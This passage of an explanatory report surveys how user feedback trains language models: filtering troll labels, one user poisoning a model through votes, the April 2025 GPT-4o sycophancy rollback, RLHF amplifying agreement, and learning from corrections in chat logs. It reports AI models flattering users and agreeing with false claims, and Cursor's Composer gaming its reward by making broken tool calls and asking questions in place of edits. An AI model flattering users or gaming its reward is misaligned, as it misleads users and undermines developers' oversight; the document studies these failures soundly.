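where f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, g(x) is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets the weight of the two. Suppose that the label on the remark about parties has f = 0.45, and α is 0.5. If the user's other messages average 0.65, the score is 0.55. If they average 0.40, the score is 0.425. With a cutoff of 0.5, the same sentence with the same label stays in the training set in the first case and drops out in the second.

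### Results with five kinds of user

The table gives the final classifier's error rate for some of the mixtures of users that Ju and colleagues tested. In every column of figures except the first, half the users were trolls of the kind shown. "Lazy" trolls assign labels at random most of the time. "Gaslight" trolls submit only hostile messages that are hard to recognise, for example because they contain no swear words, and label them all safe.

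| Treatment of the data | Helpers only | Labels reversed | Lazy | Everything marked safe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

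Against trolls who reverse labels, removing whole users did worse than removing single messages, because even these trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly. Removing both users and single messages came closest to perfect filtering. It caught 83% of the troll messages, compared with 68% when only single messages were removed. Only 54% of the messages it removed were troll messages, but removing the false labels helped the classifier more than losing the correct ones hurt it.

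None of the methods improved on ordinary training against gaslight trolls, and most did worse. Removing suspicious users raised the error rate from 21% to 38%, even though it removed 63% of the troll messages and no others. Ju and colleagues suggest that these trolls are difficult to counter partly because the data contain no correctly labelled examples of such subtle hostility. The false labels on these messages are a shared error that nothing in the training set contradicts.

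The researchers also tested detection on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's public chats that paid workers had judged. The soft score again detected bad messages better than checking each message separately. These users had not labelled anything, so the test used a safety classifier's output in place of f. It therefore measured how offensive a user's messages were, and a polite user who makes false claims would score well.

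### Users whom the method misjudges

New accounts are the most obvious problem for a user-level method, because it needs a history of each user's messages. In the example above, a developer with only three messages from each user would remove 22% of the helpers and miss 32% of the trolls. Trolls can also escape their history by opening a new account. Ju and colleagues gave every simulated user about ten messages and did not test shorter histories.

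A user's good record can also keep a false label in the data. Suppose a user is honest about everything except one politician, and the classifier gives a false label about that politician a 0.40 probability of being correct. A message-level check with a cutoff of 0.5 would remove the label. But if the user's other messages average 0.65, the soft score is 0.525 and the label stays. The trolls in the study spread their false labels over all subjects, so the study gives no error rate for users like this one.

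Coordinated groups defeat the prediction step. If 60 of 100 users agree to mark a certain insult as safe, the classifier learns their error, and the filter removes the labels of the 40 honest users. This is the same failure as with the huskies in snow, but here people cause it deliberately, as in Kearns and Li's theorem on malicious errors. The forum users who targeted Tay coordinated, whereas the trolls in Ju and colleagues' study acted separately.

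The method also can't tell whether a user is lying, mistaken, or right before others are. If a developer used it to check facts, a user who believed that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon would pass as long as enough other users agreed, but the first users to report that Kazakhstan had renamed its capital would look like trolls.

### False facts inserted by votes

BlenderBot 3's users could vote on the bot's messages but couldn't write them, which seems to limit the damage a dishonest voter can do. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user, who could only write prompts and vote on the replies, could make a model state falsehoods to everyone. They simulated the votes and trained open models of about seven billion parameters on them, as a developer might.

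The model had to choose between a false claim about an invented animal and the correct statement that no such animal exists. It chose the false claim 5% of the time before training, and up to 65% of the time after training in which a tenth of the votes came from the attacker. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The starting rate was higher there because the model often guessed. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, as with the planted medical falsehoods.

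The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers asked open questions such as "What is a wag?" (the wag is the invented animal). With the same share of dishonest votes, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 votes, half of them dishonest, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. People normally ask a chatbot open questions, so these results are a better guide to the practical danger than the 65% figure. Votes had a stronger effect on a habit the model already had. After training, 60% of its answers to open programming tasks contained an insecure setting that the attacker had voted for. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening existing behaviour is easier than replacing what a model knows with a new claim.

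The training method also affected the rate. The researchers report far lower figures with a second common method, 11% for the two-option questions and 5% for open ones, yet they call the two methods comparable.

As with the planted documents that Souly and colleagues studied, success depended mainly on the number of dishonest votes rather than their share. False financial news still had a success rate of 73% when there were 100 ordinary votes for each dishonest one. Hillel and colleagues argue that this happens because the dishonest votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and so don't cancel them. The experiments didn't include the defences of commercial services, which outsiders can't examine. A check on each user's votes might find one account that votes for the same claim hundreds of times, but it would have much less evidence if the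 votes came from hundreds of new accounts.

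## ChatGPT and Cursor: user reactions used as reward

Honest users can mislead a model too, because their reactions show whether they liked an answer, not whether it was correct. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had been trained partly on users' votes. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model on what programmers do with the code the model writes for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

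OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The company trains the model on good example answers, then applies reinforcement learning. The reward is a weighted combination of signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

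OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But OpenAI cautions that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have contributed in combination.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the votes score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If the votes make up a share w of the reward, the frank answer leads by

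0.2(1 − w) − 0.6w = 0.2 − 0.8w

At w = 20% the frank answer leads by 0.04, so training still favours frankness. Now suppose another change halves the primary signal's preference to 0.1. Without the votes, the frank answer still leads by 0.1, so testing either change separately would reveal no problem. With both changes, its lead is 0.08 − 0.12 = −0.04, and training favours flattery.

### Why the tests missed it

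OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations, which run fixed sets of questions without users, generally looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. However, OpenAI judges A/B tests by votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test largely measured the same approval that the new signal had rewarded in training.

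Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. In *2nd May 2025*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) considered OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. The testers' unease was vague, but no other check could have detected a fault that nobody had thought to measure.

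Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the second, it promised to block a release over problems such as hallucination or a bad personality even when the A/B results look good, test for sycophancy before each release, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. Long-term satisfaction may be a better signal, since people who follow bad advice have time to regret it, but they may never find out that it was bad. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that the whole industry had the problem. Neither report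 gives the weights of the signals, so outsiders can't work out how much the votes contributed.

### Why more ratings don't help

Suppose that users compare two answers of equal quality, one of which agrees with them. If they had no preference for agreement, each answer would win about half the time. Misclicks and differences in taste would make the result vary by chance, with a standard error of

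√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of ratings. For 10,000 ratings this is 0.005, or half a percentage point. Now suppose that users prefer agreement slightly, so that the agreeable answer wins 55% of the time.

| Ratings | Uncertainty from random errors | Preference for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5 points |
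| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 5 points |

The preference could easily be chance with 100 ratings, but with 10,000 it is ten times the standard error, and a system that learns from the ratings will treat the agreeable answer as better. Further ratings only increase the system's confidence in that ranking. By the (1 − 2η) formula, a random misclick rate of 10% would shrink the effect only slightly, from 5 points to 4.

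### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a developer trains a model on such ratings. The developer usually starts by training a reward model, which learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

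P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. If the agreeable answer wins 55% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.20β), where β measures how strongly training pursues the reward instead of staying close to the original model.

If a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time before this training, it will do so 23% of the time afterwards with β = 1, 41% with β = 5 and 65% with β = 10. At β = 10, a 5-point preference in the ratings therefore raises the rate of agreement by 45 points.

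This example assumes that all agreeable answers get one score and all corrections another. When scores vary, Shapira and colleagues show that whether light training makes the model more or less sycophantic depends on the average of ln(P/(1 − P)), the log-odds that the agreeable answer wins, over pairs of one agreeable and one correcting answer. Suppose nine out of ten agreeable answers beat the correction 55% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. The average is then negative, so light training makes the model less sycophantic. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, so a shortage of data can't explain the effect.

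To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the right answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed had the higher average score. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, having more answers to pick from made the chosen answer more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

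They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. ChatGPT's votes come from the people who asked the questions. To counter the bias, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim, but the developer would first have to know which claims are false.

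### How much people prefer agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference in three datasets of human choices between two answers. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user, and the two answers often tied. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid workers. In Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries, they did so 52% of the time. The 55% in the example lies between these results.

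Agreement is often appropriate, though, because users are often right. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer won about 14 percentage points more often than it lost in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. For invalid claims about morality and relationships, it won 23.4 points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points less often than it lost in Community Alignment. A developer can therefore reduce the shared error by choosing different raters or giving them a different task.

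Replacing the raters with an LLM judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions that favoured certain values, such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on instructions for each of 20 values, and on the opposite instructions. Models trained on the original instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite ones. The gap is small, and the researchers had selected values likely to produce it.

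### Sycophancy that doesn't come from ratings

Ratings can't explain all sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a version after each stage of training, using three tests that covered factual questions, opinions and personal advice. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One model, OLMo 3, became much more likely to agree with users' opinions during a final stage that rewarded verifiable answers.

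This doesn't fully rule out the ratings as a cause. Developers often generate example answers with larger models that have already had preference training, so a tendency to agree could pass from one model to the next. Yang and colleagues could not check this because the makers of those larger models keep their training methods secret.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest why earlier studies disagreed about the cause of sycophancy. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions and found two kinds, with different origins.

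The first is deference to a claim in the question. When the researchers added "I think the answer is B", even models trained only to predict text moved towards B. They generally moved further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. The second is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most models trained only to predict text kept their answers, but models trained as assistants gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was strongest after training on example answers, and preference training reduced it.

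These studies used small models and can't show why GPT-4o suddenly became more sycophantic after a year in use. But they suggest that removing the votes from the reward would still leave a good deal of sycophancy.

### Measurements of current models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 commercial and open models on 3,298 messages in which an invented user makes a doubtful claim. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding a paragraph about the user before the message raised the rate for all 14, by 7.0 points on average. The increase was smallest for Claude 4.6 Opus (0.3 points) and largest for GPT-4o Mini (21.4 points). OpenAI had also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

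A study in *Science* found that 11 models, including GPT-5, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic exchange made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict, yet they preferred the sycophantic models. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* quotes the researchers' conclusion that this creates "perverse incentives", because the harmful behaviour also attracts users. A more neutral tone made no difference, so developers can't solve the problem by making models less effusive.

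According to the Russian magazine TechInsider, a Stanford study found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with the user had grown. Still, the wide range in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results, from almost never to nearly half the time, suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce it.

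### Cursor's five-hour training loop

Programmers give a coding assistant feedback without voting, by keeping, changing or deleting what it writes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses these reactions to train Composer, its coding model. The newsletter AI Beat discussed their account in *the agent learns to dodge* (March 2026).

In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It uses these to adjust the model's weights, runs the new version through automated tests and releases it if the results are good. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day, and the reactions concern the version in training or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy and say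 they need large batches to make progress, but large batches don't correct errors that many of the reactions share.

Cursor reports an A/B test of this training on Composer 1.5, a model that Cursor had introduced in February 2026:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are Cursor's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error, and nobody outside the company has checked them. The first two probably also measure something similar to the reward, which Cursor derives from user reactions. If so, they show that training improved the reactions it targeted, but not that the code contains fewer mistakes. OpenAI's A/B test had the same weakness.

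### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer twice learned to raise its reward without writing better code. The first problem involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Training discouraged valid attempts that failed, but Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call, so invalid calls were never discouraged. Composer therefore made more of them on tasks it usually failed.

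Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0 because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, so in this example they would earn −1, less than the average for a real attempt.

The second problem involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, with a penalty for unwanted ones. A question contained no edit to penalise, so Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits. This is partly desirable, since questions are useful when a request is vague. If a wanted edit scored +1, an unwanted one −1 and a question 0, asking would score better on average only when the edit had less than a 50% chance of being wanted. But Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in their reward, the incentive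 to ask never reversed. They don't describe the quirk. A reward that penalised bad edits and gave nothing for good ones would have this effect, because asking would always be the safer choice. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

In both cases the users reacted honestly, and the fault was in the rules that converted their reactions into rewards. Those rules applied to every example, so the error was still shared. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is easier to notice with real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Cursor could notice it because it was already counting edits, but OpenAI had no comparable count of flattering answers.

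### A kept edit and a liked answer

A programmer keeping an edit from Cursor is better evidence of correctness than a user liking an answer from ChatGPT. The programmer can run the code and delete it if it fails, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT whether they were right to quit their job can't check the reply. But programmers also keep code they haven't checked.

Suppose that 30% of edits are faulty, and that users delete 60% of the faulty ones and keep everything else. Out of every 100 edits, they keep 82, of which 12, or about 15%, are faulty. The reward still favors correct edits, because users keep all of them but only 40% of the faulty ones. If a fault is hard to see, such as a security hole, users might delete only 5% of the edits that contain it, and the reward would hardly distinguish those edits from correct ones. Training on such a reward reduces the faults that users notice and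 has little effect on the rest.

Cursor usually gets a reaction within an hour of an edit, so an edit that causes a fault a week later may already have counted as a success. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single change.

Votes on answers can do more harm than kept code edits. A kept edit gives the model almost no information about a fault that users can't see, but when users vote for a false answer because it agrees with them, they train the model to give that answer.

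## Corrections found in chat logs

A user's next message often identifies the mistake in an answer, which a vote doesn't do. Someone who asks for houses to rent in Leeds may reply "I meant flats", and someone who notices a wrong date may type the right one. Such messages are implicit feedback, since nobody asked the user to rate anything. Developers can search old conversations for them and turn them into training targets. Researchers disagree about how much this improves a model.

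### Two public chat logs

Most open research on the subject uses two collections of about a million conversations each. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share the transcripts, and collected chats from April 2023 to May 2024. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains chats with 25 models from two websites, Chatbot Arena and a demo of the open model Vicuna.

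| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Users (approximate) | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| User messages per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average length of a user's message | 296 tokens | 70 tokens |
| Share in English | 53% | 78% |

Many LMSYS users came to test and compare models, while WildChat users mostly wanted help with a task. Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of English opening prompts from WildChat and found that 62% were requests for help with writing or similar tasks, while only 6% were requests for factual information. Many corrections in WildChat are therefore about what the user wanted rather than about facts.

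A later release extends WildChat to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the conversations from before September 2024 because the later data contain huge spikes of mostly non-conversational traffic. Most of the usable corrections were therefore written in response to models that are now several generations old.

### How researchers find the feedback

Researchers commonly sort a user's reply to a chatbot into one of five categories of feedback, which Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend proposed in 2024. A sixth category is for replies that contain no feedback.

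| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "I'm asking when people could first cross it" |
| Correction | "No, it was 1989" |
| Complaint | "That's wrong" |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" |

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations by hand. They measured how well two people agreed on the labels with Cohen's kappa,

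κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which the two agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.70 for whether a message contained any feedback and 0.60 for its exact category.

Hand labelling is too slow for a million conversations, so Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead. On their fully labelled conversations, it found 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. For every 100 messages with feedback, a data set built this way would include 36 of them, plus about 23 messages without feedback.

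Estimates of how common feedback is depend on how feedback is defined. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used a list of 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found feedback in 12.8% of WildChat conversations with more than one user message. Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta, in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), counted any refinement of an earlier request as feedback, and classified 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat that way. Praise made up only 1.25%.

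### A gain on short questions only

To test whether complaints help a model learn, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn negative feedback. It wrote one set from the requests alone and another after also seeing the original answers and the users' replies. The researchers then trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations from each set. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets, the difference in results between them measures what the feedback added.

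GPT-4 judged the trained models on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 questions written by researchers, averaging 92 tokens each. WildBench has harder requests from real users, averaging 499 tokens each.

| Model and chat log | MT-Bench, without feedback | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, without feedback | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
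| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Feedback raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four cases and lowered the WildBench score in all four. With feedback, Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than it had before this training (26.0).

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely. In the Leeds example, the user asks for houses and then writes "I meant flats", so the new answer lists flats. Training on that answer makes the model more likely to list flats when somebody asks for houses, even if that person does want houses.

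What a system can learn from a user's complaint depends partly on the quality of the user's first prompt. Liu and colleagues scored prompts on seven criteria, such as specificity and complexity. In the LMSYS logs, prompts that led to negative feedback had an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.31 for random prompts, so some of those complaints probably reflect vague requests. The WildChat logs showed no such difference.

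Praise was even less reliable. The LMSYS prompts that led to praise had the lowest average score, 0.18, and many were jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its safety rules and encourage it when it does. In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise scored highest. Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler training method that promotes praised answers and suppresses those that drew complaints. It lowered Vicuna's WildBench score to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and 24.3 with WildChat.

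### WildFeedback's pairs of answers

Shi and colleagues use the complaint to build a pair of answers, one better and one worse. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 marks each user message that expresses satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 summarises what the user wanted, for example "prefers concise and direct answers".
3. The answer that drew the complaint becomes the worse one. GPT-4 writes the better one with the summary as an instruction, along with a reminder to be safe.
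4. A smaller model trains first on the better answers and then on the pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

This produced 20,281 pairs from WildChat. Training on them raised the small model Phi 3's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, from 24.3% to 34.9%. But much of that gain came from imitating GPT-4. For a comparison data set without user feedback, GPT-4 wrote two answers to each of 20,000 other prompts and picked the better one. Phi 3 reached 32.5% when trained on that set, and another model, Qwen 2, did slightly better with it than with the users' feedback (40.6% against 39.4%).

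Factual errors were among the most common reasons for dissatisfaction. When a user disputes a fact, GPT-4 summarises the objection as a preference and writes an answer that fits that preference. The method has safeguards against harmful requests but does not check whether the user was right. Shi and colleagues warn that feedback may be noisy or malicious.

### Meta's rewrites and user histories

In Jin and colleagues' first method, user-guided rewrites, the model corrects its own answers. They replaced ChatGPT's answers in the WildChat conversations with answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the model they wanted to train. Where a user had refined a request or objected to an answer, Llama used that message to rewrite its own answer, and the original and the rewrite formed a pair for DPO. But the users had been reacting to ChatGPT's answers, so their objections may not always have fit Llama's.

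Jin and colleagues also summarised each user's past conversations in a short profile, or persona, and included it in the training prompt. The model can then treat a request for more statistics as one user's preference and is less likely to apply it to everyone. This addresses the problem of the houses in Leeds if the preference lasts.

The second method covers requests that drew no reaction from the user. Llama writes 64 answers to each request, a reward model given the user's persona scores them, and the best and worst answers become a pair.

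An LLM judge compared the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones, taking the user's history into account. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training. It won 46.3% after training on rewrites it had produced without seeing the feedback, and 52.0% after training on rewrites produced with the feedback. On AlpacaEval 2, which doesn't take the user into account, the feedback made almost no difference (35.2% against 34.7%), so its main benefit was in matching individual tastes.

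The rewrites also needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, and any pair of low overall quality. Without these filters, the improvement in the user-based comparison shrank from more than 20 points to 2.5. The filters remove some harmful feedback, but they can also remove a true correction if the reward model scores it below the original.

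### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a second answer. Their method takes the original answer and computes the probability of each of its tokens twice with the same model. The first time, the model sees the conversation up to that point. The second time, it also sees the user's later reply, as a hint about what to write. Each token then gets the score

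A = ln( p(token | conversation, reply) / p(token | conversation) )

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. Training makes tokens with a positive score more probable and those with a negative score less so. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Here the model learns to imitate itself as it would have answered in hindsight.

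In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only". Suppose the model gave the comma a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.1 after seeing the complaint. The comma's score is ln(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, so training discourages the model from continuing after "YES". If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 0.70 to 0.77, its score is +0.10 and training hardly changes it. The method therefore identifies which part of the answer was wrong. If the user changes the subject instead, the scores stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

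Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback collection. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 62.5% to 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When it was trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, its AlpacaEval score still rose to 50.7%, but its score on a test of hard problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. These changes are small, but the method doesn't need a stronger model to write better answers.

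The method adapts quickly to whatever a user wants. When a simulated user preferred short, casual answers for 250 exchanges and then demanded the opposite, the model soon reversed its style. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish benign from hostile feedback.

Hindsight training also cannot distinguish a true correction from a false one. Suppose a user asks whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the model correctly answers "No", and the user insists that it is. If the objection lowers the probability of "No" from 0.95 to 0.60, the score is −0.46 and training weakens the right answer for everyone who asks later. If the probability falls only to 0.94, the score is −0.01. The damage therefore depends on how readily the model gives in, and Yao and colleagues found that models trained as assistants often abandon correct answers when a user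 objects. Hindsight training could make that habit permanent by writing the result into the weights.

### A reply in defence of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback works well but the usual evaluations fail to show it. They had a large model, Gemini-3-Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. Another model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, read the feedback and judged whether each revision had fixed the issue.

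The real complaints came from a collection of public chat logs. Gemini-3-Flash classified each complaint by whether it should also apply to all future users who ask the same question, in order to remove matters of taste. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the complaint fails this test, because the next person may eat meat. A complaint that the recipe leaves out the cooking time would pass. Of the complaints, 47.9% passed, and the rest would have been poor targets for a model that serves everyone. A person who reviewed 165 of the classifications agreed with 86.1% of them.

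With feedback, the share of issues fixed rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used Gemini-3.1-Pro as an ordinary LLM judge, showing it the conversation and the two revisions but not the feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the issue, the judge preferred it in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

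They attribute this partly to a preference for polish. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, while those made with feedback contained more of substance. The judge also tends to miss the same errors as the model it is judging. When Gemini-3-Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the right one 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix alone, but 72.2% for errors it could fix only with help. A user's correction is most useful when it contains something the model doesn't know, which is also when an LLM judge is least able to recognise its value.

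### How reliable the figures are

The figures from real chats depend on Gemini-3.1-Pro's decisions about which issues were fixed. When people checked a small sample of these decisions, with 63 usable examples, the kappa was only 0.24. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can be low even when raw agreement is fairly high. If a person and the model each answer "fixed" 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of cases by chance, so agreement on 76% gives a kappa of 0.25. Even so, the measure is too unreliable to support exact percentages.

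The measure also favours revisions made with feedback, because it is based on whether a revision addresses the complaint that the model had just read. If a complaint was mistaken, a judge that preferred the other revision may have been right. Some of the judge's apparent errors are probably errors in the measure, so the 34% may overstate the blind spot.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues have better evidence from 2,000 artificial cases, where they knew what was wrong. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model insert one error at a time, for example by reversing cause and effect or replacing one programming library with another. They also generated feedback that explained how to fix each error. In these cases, the kappa was 0.81. Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. When only one revision was correct, the judge preferred it 54.6% of the time for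 the large model and 80.9% for the small model, whose remaining errors were easier for the judge to spot. The blind spot therefore seems to exist, but it seems less severe than the results from real chats suggest.

This could explain part of Liu and colleagues' disappointing results. They also used a reward model to compare the new answers directly. On the LMSYS data, the answer written with feedback won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the feedback, and 19% when it wasn't. The losses on WildBench are harder to explain this way, because the models there were answering new questions rather than revising answers that a user had corrected. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect feedback to help in training too, but they only tested revisions.

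### Following a correction and being right

Both sides of this dispute mostly measure whether a model did what the user asked or whether a judge liked the result. They seldom check whether the user's correction was true. This check hardly matters when a user wants a more formal email, but it matters when the user disputes a fact.

Suppose users correct 1,000 factual answers. In 700 cases the answer was wrong and the correction is true, and in the other 300 the answer was right and the correction is false. A compliant model adopts 90% of the true corrections and 90% of the false ones. A more careful model adopts 95% of the true corrections and 20% of the false ones.

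| Model | Corrections followed | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 90% | 660 of 1,000 |
| Careful | 72.5% | 905 of 1,000 |

A test of whether the model addressed the feedback would rank the compliant model first, even though that model gives 245 fewer right answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter reduces this problem only a little. The filter uses a model to check whether a complaint identifies a factual error or another general fault, but that model has no outside source to consult. A confident false correction about the Great Wall therefore looks like a complaint that should apply to everyone.

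One of Jin and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing truth. They took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems from PRM800K, in which people had marked the wrong steps, and simulated users who pointed to the error without correcting it ("Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error"). Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning tests with known answers rose from 26.5% to 31.8% after it was trained on the rewrites. PRM800K has some labelling errors, but most of the complaints were justified. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from mostly true complaints, but it did not test what happens when many are false.

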